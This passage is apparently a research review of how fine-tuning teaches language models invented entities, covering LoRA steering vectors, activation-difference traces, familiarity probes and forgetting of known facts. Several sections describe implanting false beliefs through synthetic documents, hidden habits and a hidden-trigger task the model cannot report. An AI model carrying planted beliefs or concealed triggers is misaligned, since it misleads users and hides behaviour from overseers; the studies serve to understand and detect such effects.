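Here $h^{\text{base}}(s)$ and $h^{\text{ft}}(s)$ are the vectors before and after fine-tuning, $g$ is a shift applied to all text, and $e(s)$ is the part specific to the name. The split is a simplification, but it shows that an experiment that looks only at the taught name measures $g + e(s)$ and cannot separate the two.

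### A whole training run in one vector

The shared part can account for a surprising amount. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which a fine-tuned model has to use information that its training examples only imply. In one task, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B learned to always pick the safer of two options, although no example said which option was safe. The researchers then tested whether the model would describe itself as cautious. They applied LoRA only to the MLP blocks, and in many runs to a single layer.

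To find out what the LoRA did, they ran text through the trained layer with and without it and subtracted the outputs to get the vector the LoRA adds at each token. They collected these vectors for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The absolute value of the similarity was almost always close to 1 across the 780 pairs. The LoRA had a rank of 64, so it could have written in 64 independent directions, but it used essentially one, even on the unrelated passage.

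This test doesn't account for the length or sign of the vectors, so the LoRA could still add a long vector at some tokens and a short or reversed one at others. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether a constant vector could replace the LoRA. They first averaged the LoRA's vectors and added the result to the original model. On a task about recognizing an arithmetic function, this worked about as well as the LoRA in early layers, though less reliably. They also trained a single vector from scratch in place of the LoRA. On every task except one with a hidden trigger, the trained vector did at least as well as the LoRA on questions unlike the training examples.

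For the cautious model, the vector was interpretable with the logit lens. Its top tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with similar words in Chinese, Japanese and Kannada.

### A city known only by its distances

The Cities task in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) is closer to teaching an entity. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as City 50337. They then trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these places and known cities, with noise added to the distances. A typical example states that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so none was close enough to reveal the answer, and no example said which city a code name stood for.

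Ten models were each trained on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per code name. Afterwards, they named the right city 56% of the time. When they had to choose a typical food from a list where the other options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%.

The baseline controls for a global shift. To compute it, the researchers asked the same question about the other four code names and scored the answers as if they were about City 50337. If training had only made the models more likely to mention Paris, they would answer "Paris" just as often for the other code names, and their score for City 50337 would be no higher than the baseline. The models consistently beat the baseline, so they must have told the code names apart.

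Wang and colleagues used a simpler version with one code name, which stood for Tokyo in the run they describe most fully. They added the trained vector only at the code name's tokens, not at the last token before the answer as in the task about caution. The model could then answer some questions about the hidden city, but only when they added the vector in layers 14 to 16.

The trained vector acts only at the name because the researchers put it there. The LoRA was active at every token, and the cosine test suggests that it pushed unrelated text along the same line as the training text. The experiment shows that a change at the name is sufficient, which agrees with the film experiments that grafted weights at an actor's name. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning limits its changes to the name. Because the experiment used only one code name, it also can't show whether one vector could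 distinguish five cities.

The result suggests that the model links the new name to an entity it already represents, without building a new one. The vector makes "City 12345" work as an alias for Tokyo, and the original weights supply the country and the food, which the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, John Doe's name leads to Tokyo, and from there to Japanese.

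The vector that links a code name to a concept need not resemble the model's own representation of that concept. Wang and colleagues also built a vector directly, by subtracting the code name's activations from those of the real concept. Adding it in early layers worked well too, but the trained vectors had very little in common with it, and those from different random seeds were not very similar to one another. Both comparisons are illustrated with the arithmetic functions, not the cities. For Tokyo, the logit lens on the vector extracted from the LoRA returned fragments such as "teger", "URI" and "engender". A researcher who looked for Tokyo in the code name's activations by comparing vectors or reading token lists could easily miss it.

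Training with LoRA on all layers, which is closer to ordinary practice, gave scores close to zero on the Cities questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that single-layer training does better because it overfits less. The evidence for an alias in Gemma therefore comes from single-layer training, which could change the model very little. GPT-3.5 succeeded at the task after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, whose method is not public.

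### What a single vector can't explain

Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the concept and training only finds a vector that steers toward it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) makes the same assumption about mathematical reasoning. Its trained vectors performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on almost every combination of model and test, and where they fell short, LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning.

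An invented person has no earlier representation to steer toward. A constant vector could make a model more likely to answer film questions with an actor's name, but it could hardly store which of hundreds of actors appeared with which. It also could not help a model choose between 317 and 305 yellow cards for the invented referee in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. When a model recalls many arbitrary pairings like these, some of the change from fine-tuning must depend on the name.

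However, a constant vector can produce answers that depend on the prompt. In the task with a hidden trigger, the model had to choose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token in both cases, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the kind it had trained on. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes the query at the last token, so that attention picks up information the trigger's tokens already carried. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the effect disappeared. With either the vector or the LoRA, the model failed the harder test of reporting that it had such a trigger.

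The same could happen with a taught name. If the model answers differently for the taught name and an untaught one, fine-tuning may have changed how the model uses the vectors at the names when it processes the end of the prompt, without changing the vectors themselves.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured the global shift directly in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using a method they call the Activation Difference Lens.

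1. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning and save the vectors at the first five tokens, in the middle layer.
2. For each of the five positions $j$, they average the difference over the $N$ samples:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

3. They translate $\bar\delta_j$ into words with a method called Patchscope. They take a prompt that repeats one word after another ("man" then "man", "hello" then "hello") and write a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ over the vector at its end. The model then tends to output a word for whatever the inserted vector represents.
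4. They also add a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the model answers 20 unrelated requests.

Web text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, so anything recognizable in $\bar\delta_j$ belongs to the shared part of the change.

The team applied this to 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned a false claim through SDF. The five claims concerned cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion, a comment in computer code, the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and Roman concrete. After training on false baking advice, Gemma 3 1B produced "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean word for science in the Patchscope test. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "Cake Baking Method". Across the kinds of model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant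 to the training data.

To check that they weren't reading too much into such lists, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had trained on, without telling it anything about the training data. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to the model and its original version. Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the SDF models, a grade of 2 meant that the description identified the topic, and higher grades required specific false facts, such as baking at 450°F. The comparison agents saw only the models' normal answers to the same 20 requests.

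| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These figures cover all 33 models, including some that learned a behaviour rather than a claim. The difference between the last two columns matters for taught entities. The shift usually reveals the topic, but much less often the particular facts.

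Training all the weights instead of using LoRA left a slightly stronger trace, so the shift is not a side effect of LoRA. The trace depends on how narrow the data is. The team found little or no trace of this kind when it compared three models before and after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

### Why the shift appears and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to their original values along one direction only:

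$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto $\bar\delta$, so the reset changes only that component of the fine-tuned activations. The reset raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the shift helps only with the narrow data. It slightly raised the web-text loss in Gemma 3 1B, but resetting along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so the increase may not be specific to $\bar\delta$.

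Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much of the shift. Each SDF model had trained on 40,000 documents. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the shift considerably, and adding 80,000 brought the steered answers close to what the models write without steering. With equal amounts of web text and SDF documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Slocum and colleagues use this equal mixture in their SDF pipeline, so models trained with it should show much less of the shift than the ones in the table.

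The remedy can also weaken the implanted claim. The researchers scored belief by averaging three tests: a two-option question, an open question, and a choice between descriptions of the true and false worlds. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with only 4,000 web texts, but the belief score fell too. The score fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief score. Part of what looks like knowledge of the claim may therefore come from the global shift, or the shift and the belief score may both grow with the amount of concentrated training. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and the belief tests are limited evidence of how the model represents the claim.

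### Controls for a taught entity

Neither study examined the name of an invented entity. Wang and colleagues used code names for things the model already represented, and the five SDF claims were about familiar subjects. But the two studies show which comparisons an experiment on a taught name needs.

The most important control for a shift toward the topic is an untaught name of the same type and length, which is also the natural baseline for spelling effects. Suppose that during training the attributes rate for hockey rises from 10% to 40% at the invented player's name and from 10% to 35% at untaught names in the same sentences. Then only 5 of the 30 percentage points are specific to him. Names unrelated to hockey would be a weaker comparison, because the topic shift may be larger for names that resemble those in the training data.

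A researcher can estimate $g$ by measuring $\bar\delta$ on unrelated web pages, reset $\bar\delta$ as Minder and colleagues did, and check whether the facts are still readable at the name. This control can remove too much, because a hockey player's own facts also lie partly along the direction for hockey. The result is therefore convincing if the facts survive but ambiguous if they disappear.

Teaching a model different facts about several entities of one type avoids that ambiguity. The entities share a topic, so scoring each answer against the other taught names, as Treutlein and colleagues did, cancels any effect common to all of them. The same test applies to activations. A probe for a player's team should give the right team at each player's name, not the same team at all of them.

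Experiments also need to test existing entities, since a global shift may change what the model outputs about them. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains models on geometry problems about cities identified only by number, then adds new cities from "Atlantis" through fine-tuning. It uses problems for which adding the new cities doesn't change the correct answers about the old ones. If the model's answer about two old cities changes, fine-tuning has altered more than the new entities.

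## Does a model come to treat a taught entity as familiar?

Steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that even if fine-tuning has attached facts to an invented name, the model may fail to use them while it still processes the name as unknown. So it matters whether teaching also changes the model's internal signal that the name is familiar.

A search found no direct test of whether teaching a model about an entity makes the model treat it as familiar. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies that varied something else or measured something close to familiarity. To test this directly, researchers could invent a few hundred names, read a known-entity latent or a familiarity probe at the last token of each, teach the model facts about half of the names, and read the signal at every name again. If it rose only at the taught names, teaching would have created familiarity.

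Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, came closest to testing this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question-answer pairs, raising the share of facts the model had not known beforehand from 0 to 100% in seven steps. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for latents in the middle layer that became steadily more or less active as that share rose. They found between 160 and 713 latents in each direction, at most 2.2% of the dictionary, so learning new facts does change the activations in a regular way. But they measured the latents on held-out questions, not on the facts the models had just learned, and selected them by trend alone. The two Llama latents they interpret respond to places. Measuring the known-entity latents on the newly learned names in the same models would come close to testing whether the models treat those names as familiar.

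### Does familiarity grow with exposure?

Familiarity signals seem to reflect what a model has read. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an entity occurred in a model's pretraining data. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes scored above 0.90 AUROC, and they worked best just before the middle layers. They did worst on the relation between people and locations, possibly because many of the supposedly synthetic names in that set occurred in the Pile and so were not new to the model. If the signal reflects exposure to text, more text about a name should strengthen it, including text seen after pretraining.

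*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides some evidence that later training makes a model treat taught entities as familiar. In his earlier study, even the smallest model easily distinguished famous names from invented ones. For the new study, he collected 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and sorted them into ten equal groups by popularity, measured by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia. He added 240 invented names that follow Polish word formation and have nearly the same token counts as the real names.

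Brzezinka tested twelve chat models from four families. For each, he trained a probe to separate the most popular 30% of real entities from the invented names, using the activations at the end of a question asked in Polish, such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence". The probe's score for a name is its estimated probability that the entity is real. He then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and page views among real entities only. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the entities in the same order as page views and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

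| Family | Training on Polish | Correlation with popularity | Real against invented names (AUROC, largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Polish-centred pretraining | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Continued pretraining of other models on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 (2 models) | No special focus | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | No special focus | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.86 |

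In every model family, the probe distinguished real names from invented ones better than a classifier given only their spelling, which reached 0.79. The probe's score rose with popularity in the Polish-adapted models, but in Gemma and Qwen a little-known footballer scored about as high as a national star. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the correlation between score and popularity stayed near zero in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

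The PLLuM models allow a before-and-after comparison because each has the same architecture and tokenizer as the model it was built from. Developers made the 12-billion-parameter version by continuing the pretraining of Mistral-NeMo on Polish text, and the 8-billion version by doing the same with Llama 3.1. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo to 0.28 in the 12-billion version, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 to 0.36 in the 8-billion version. Continued pretraining thus appears to turn a signal that mostly separates real names from invented ones into a more graded one.

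This is not proof. The twelve models are closer to four independent observations, because models in a family share data and training methods. The PLLuM models have also gone through instruction tuning, so Polish text may not be the only difference within each pair. Brzezinka fitted a new probe to each model, so a higher correlation could mean that training made existing information easier to read rather than adding new information. Fitting a probe before the Polish training and applying it unchanged afterwards would help to separate these possibilities.

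Page views are also only a proxy for exposure. The study doesn't measure how often each entity appears in the Polish training text, so it can't show that names with more new text became more familiar to the model. The original pretraining probably left some trace of most of the entities, and the additional text may have strengthened it. The study doesn't show whether a few thousand documents can create a signal for a name with no trace at all, and continued pretraining on a whole language uses far more text than that.

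### When familiarity affects the answer

Many models hardly ever decline to answer, as Brzezinka's earlier study found for Bielik, which limits the simpler test of asking about a taught name and checking whether the model still declines. Of the largest models in the new study's four families, only Gemma-4-12B declined, in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities and 246 of 400 about invented ones. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their activations separated real names from invented ones. Gemma's refusals also depended heavily on the type of entity. It declined 52 to 64% of the time for real people and 3% of the time for real cities.

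In models that do refuse questions about unfamiliar entities, the representation of familiarity can control whether they refuse. Brzezinka took the average activation for famous athletes in Gemma-4-12B and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. He then added multiples of this difference at layer 30 while the model answered. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Adding random vectors of the same size garbled the text but never produced a refusal.

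He also found a second direction, at layer 44, by comparing questions the model refused with ones it answered. Pushing the model away from refusal along this direction halved its refusals about unfamiliar athletes, but pushing it toward refusal had little effect. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.14, so the familiarity direction isn't simply the refusal direction.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of entity. Brzezinka also computed the directions from the same 42 athletes per group that he tested them on, and he added the directions at every position of the text. As with the steering in Gemma 2, the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction this way. Still, it suggests that a model could answer questions about a taught name either because the name has become familiar or because the model answers questions about any name.

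Fine-tuning on new entities can itself change that general habit. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model which has trouble learning the right answers to unfamiliar examples can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. The best answer that ignores the question is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

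Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer (or reward) for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The team calls this an intelligent "blind guess" and predicts that the model will fall back on it for new unfamiliar questions.

To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, each on a different dataset. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct answer a low probability. In the first dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters,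 and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

A second experiment used trivia questions with short answers, and compared three versions of the training data.

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions.
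- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to questions at random, the rate of that reply did not depend on familiarity.

The third version is the important control. When the training data supplied a reply, the model learned to tie it to whether a question was familiar, so it must have some internal way of telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that chat training seems to attach refusal to a signal already in the base model.

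Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes whole answers, had the same effect. In one trivia setup, a correct answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored −3. In the other, "I don't know" scored 0. A model that guesses correctly a quarter of the time would average $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$ points, which is better than abstaining in the first setup and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained in the first setup increasingly guessed, and the other increasingly abstained.

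Every example about an invented person is unfamiliar when training starts. If all the examples give a confident birthplace or employer, the model's blind guess will also be a confident birthplace or employer, and the model may give one for people it was never taught about. The familiarity signal for those untaught names could be unchanged if training changed only the answer the model gives in response to it. Kang and colleagues measured familiarity through the original model's answers and did not look at activations, so their results can't distinguish this from a change in the signal. They also studied short and multiple-choice answers to real-world questions, whereas a model trained on an invented entity long enough to learn its facts may rely less on the blind guess.

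### Do taught names pass as real?

Training on synthetic documents can change whether a model's answers imply that an entity exists. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its invented assistant, PRISM-4. Each of the four training sets gave the assistant a different hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare. The main purpose was to give the trained model the same habit, but the team also measured whether the model treated the two names as real.

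They used short questions with two possible endings, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", followed by "real" or "fictional". If $\tilde P$ is the probability of an ending, adjusted for its length in tokens, the score for entity $e$ with question form $f$ and system prompt $\sigma$ is

$$p(e,f,\sigma) = \frac{\tilde P(\text{real})}{\tilde P(\text{real}) + \tilde P(\text{fictional})}$$

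If the adjusted probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the score is 0.75, no matter how the model distributes the remaining probability. The final score averages over several system prompts and seven question forms, some of which use "invented" or "made up" instead of "fictional".

The comparison names fall into three groups, each with people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. There are 50 real entities (Marie Curie, penicillin), 49 famous fictional ones (Sherlock Holmes, HAL 9000) and 47 names made up for the study (Ilse Vantreave, Orrenhaus Labs). The team searched the web to check that the made-up names don't belong to real entities. The five "target" items are different phrasings of Nexus Research and PRISM-4, so the study has only two taught names.

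Nutter and colleagues compared the usual method, training the chat model directly on the documents, with one they call grafting. In grafting, they train the base model, the version before chat training, and add the resulting weight change to the chat model. As in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the change applies at every token. The table gives Qwen3-14B's average scores, in percent, for the five target items and for a sample of 40 names from each comparison group. The trained columns average over the four training sets.

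| Names | Before training | Chat model trained directly | Weight change grafted from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught (Nexus Research, PRISM-4) | 17 | 94 | 97 |
| Real | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Famous fictional | 7 | 53 | 29 |
| Made up, never taught | 6 | 60 | 23 |

Direct training and grafting both made the model treat the taught names as real, with scores slightly above those of real entities. These scores alone don't show that synthetic documents give an invented entity the same standing as a known one, because after direct training the model also gave a score of 60% to made-up names that appeared in none of the documents. The taught names gained 77 percentage points and the untaught ones gained 54, so most of the increase was not specific to what the documents taught. With grafting, the taught names gained 80 points and the untaught ones gained 17. Subtracting one gain from the other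 gives only a rough measure because the taught names were already near the maximum, but the difference between the methods is large.

The larger Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. Direct training raised its score for untaught made-up names from 21% to 71%, while grafting raised it only to 28%. Before any document training, the model already scored 56% on the taught names, with large differences between the five phrasings. "PRISM-4" sounds like a plausible product name, and one of the test's system prompts is labelled PRISM-4. Both may have raised this score.

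The score considers only two endings, which together often had little probability, so the team also sampled free continuations and had another language model judge whether they asserted that the entity exists. For untaught made-up names in the directly trained Qwen model, 58% of the classifiable replies did. The two methods agreed less well on famous fictional names, where sampling gave 30% and the score gave 53%. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on the scoring method, but the exact percentages do. The researchers also chose question forms and names that the original models classified well, which makes the models look especially accurate before training but shouldn't favor either training method.

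### Real, true and familiar

Treating an entity as real is different from treating its name as familiar. Before direct training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, although its pretraining data surely included a great deal about him. Afterward it gave him 55%. Documents about an AI company can hardly have made him more familiar, so the training changed how the model answers questions about existence. For the same reason, a score of 94% for PRISM-4 doesn't show that a known-entity latent would be active on its name.

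Nutter and colleagues also trained a truth probe on the original model's activations for 1,600 true and false statements about unrelated topics, then applied it to the models' activations for statements such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". In Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and made-up names shrank from 30 points to 10 after direct training and to 19 after grafting. This time, the gap shrank mostly because real names scored lower. After direct training, their score fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%.

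When asked directly, the model was much more willing to call a made-up name real, but its internal representation of the corresponding statement barely moved toward true. The probe's ability to tell real names from fictional and made-up ones also fell from 0.84 to 0.65, which might mean that the fine-tuned activations fit the old probe less well. It still worked on the unrelated facts, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on plain statements in every Qwen model from this stage. A familiarity probe fitted before training could degrade in the same way. If its score at a taught name rose by ten points while its scores for known names fell, the change would be hard to interpret without refitting the probe.

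### When untaught names start to look known

Several changes can make an untaught name look known after fine-tuning. The familiarity signal may rise for every name. The model may have learned to give confident answers about unfamiliar names, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Or it may have become more inclined to answer "real" about any name. Only the first is a change in familiarity, and none of these studies measured it.

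How far the effect spreads depends on the training. Putting a masked tag at the start of each document, as Slocum and colleagues do, lowered the score for untaught made-up names in the directly trained Qwen model from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the habit the documents were meant to instill. The main experiments used only synthetic documents, so mixing in web pages may reduce the effect. In a test with five false claims in Qwen3-14B, direct training narrowed the gap between real and made-up names from 87 to 67 points, whereas training on the PRISM-4 documents had narrowed it to 31.

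On the five false claims, grafting did not work better just because it taught the model less. The team stopped direct training at the earliest point where the model believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one. For names unrelated to the claims, the gap between real and made-up ones was then 60 points, compared with 81 for grafting. On the PRISM-4 documents, however, the grafted Llama model did show the intended habit far less often.

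The timing of the documents may matter most. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary web text, then gave it chat training on 200,000 examples. This model scored the taught names at about 95%, compared with 53% for a control given only web text, but it scored untaught made-up names just 5 points higher than the control did. A model can therefore come to treat a taught name as real without much change to other invented names. The comparison model that received the documents after chat training scored those names at 61%, but it trained on synthetic documents alone, without the ordinary text that weakened the global shift in the experiments by Minder and colleagues. Some of the difference may therefore come from the web text rather than the order of training.

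## What happens to known entities when new ones are taught?

Teaching a model new entities can damage its recall of old ones. A model that has learned the countries of several thousand invented towns may start to place Milan in Greece. The pattern of such errors is evidence about where the model stores the new entities. If it stored them separately from the entities it learned in pretraining, the old facts would stay intact. If it stores both together, the damage should be worst for old entities whose representations resemble the new ones. But a general shift in the model's activations, like the one Minder and colleagues measured, could also prevent the model from recalling old facts that it still stores.

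### New facts cause the loss, not fine-tuning itself

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that the larger the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data, the more often a model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. They also introduced SLiCK, a method that sorts facts by asking a model the same question many times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact is highly known if the model always answers correctly, unknown if it never does, and maybe known or weakly known if its answers are inconsistent.

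*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a rebuilt version of the experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country of a place or the language of a book, and tested on highly known facts that were not in the training data. During the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A copy trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone does not cause the loss. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

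Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably, dropping from about 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts. For weakly known facts, however, accuracy was about 15% at first and 14% after training on the mixture, but only 4 to 5% after training on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes barely accessible ones harder to recall.

The main loss has three possible explanations. The model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has stored the answer, as in the "blind guess" of Kang and colleagues. It may run out of storage, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that have similar representations. Under the first two explanations, only the amount of new material should matter, whereas interference should depend on which entities the new facts are about.

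### Invented names that resemble real cities do more damage

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a country at random. Some names recombined tokens from real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions were otherwise the same. In each run, they taught the model between 1,000 and 1 million of these places, and it learned all of them.

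After the model was taught a million places with name-like labels, its accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. When the places had identifiers instead, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points. Limited storage and a habit of confident answering don't seem to explain this difference, because both should also have reduced accuracy with identifiers. Replacing the real country names with invented ones or identifiers hardly changed the losses, which stayed at 38 to 41 points for places with name-like labels and about 4 points for places with identifiers.

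The team then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each recombined name with tokens from random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's representations of each group were to those of real cities. They used cosine similarity to real cities' vectors at the last token of the name in the last layer, and a linear probe trained to tell real cities from entities that are not places. The last column shows how much accuracy on old facts fell after the model learned 10,000 places of each kind.

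| Names | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Points lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cities | – | 0.91 | – |
| Recombined tokens | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |

The more a group of names resembled real cities beforehand, the more the model forgot. The probe is a weaker measure of this resemblance than cosine similarity. It worked reliably only in the final layers, and when the team repeated the measurement twice with fewer names, the order of the groups appeared in only one run. The order by cosine similarity held in both repetitions and at every layer after the earliest ones. The probe also measures whether a name looks like a city rather than whether the model is familiar with it, since the model has no facts about Bergadena.

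Code names are convenient for invented entities because the model has no earlier associations with them, but these results suggest that experiments using them may underestimate the damage that realistic names cause to other entities. A model can recall both kinds of name equally well even when their effects on other entities differ greatly.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the vectors of held-out entities during training, at the last token of the name in layer 14 of 28. In the first epoch, these vectors moved by about 5% (one minus their cosine similarity to the originals), whichever names the model was learning. With identifiers the movement stopped there, but with name-like places it continued to about 11%. The old vectors also moved away from the vectors of the new places and changed their positions relative to one another, so much of the damage seems to lie in the name-specific changes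 $e(s)$ rather than the shared shift $g$.

### A model of the interference

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues describe factual recall as an associative memory. Each entity $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ stores all the facts, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ for entity $x$:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

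Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new entity $j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the scores of an old entity $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction for $j$. The first part depends only on the answers. The second part is the overlap between the two keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches the old entity.

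Suppose the answer part is 0.02 for each new town in Greece, and the model scores Italy 0.5 higher than Greece for Milan. If the new towns have name-like labels and their keys overlap with Milan's by 0.7, each town raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, and the model places Milan in Greece after 36 towns. If the overlap is only 0.1, as it might be for identifiers, each town adds 0.002, and the change takes more than 250 towns.

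In the experiments, the new towns belonged to many countries, so their effects partly cancel. What remains varies more as the overlaps add up, and the team estimates the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

where $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function (not the shared shift). An uncertain old fact has a small lead, so it is easier to lose, which fits the larger loss among maybe-known facts.

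The formula ranks the four groups of names correctly when each has 10,000 facts, but it works less well across different amounts of data. The average similarity of 0.45 for identifiers gives an $S_h$ of about 200,000 for a million of them. For 10,000 recombined names, $S_h$ can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused at most 4 points of forgetting, while the 10,000 names caused 10.3. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to nearly all vectors and irrelevant to recall. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts orderings. They also acknowledge that the derivation assumes each new fact has an answer that no other fact shares, new or old, which was not true of their data.

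### Protecting old facts during training

The same study tested several ways to limit the loss, using the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training | New facts recalled | Held-out old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Only MLP blocks trained | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Only attention trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
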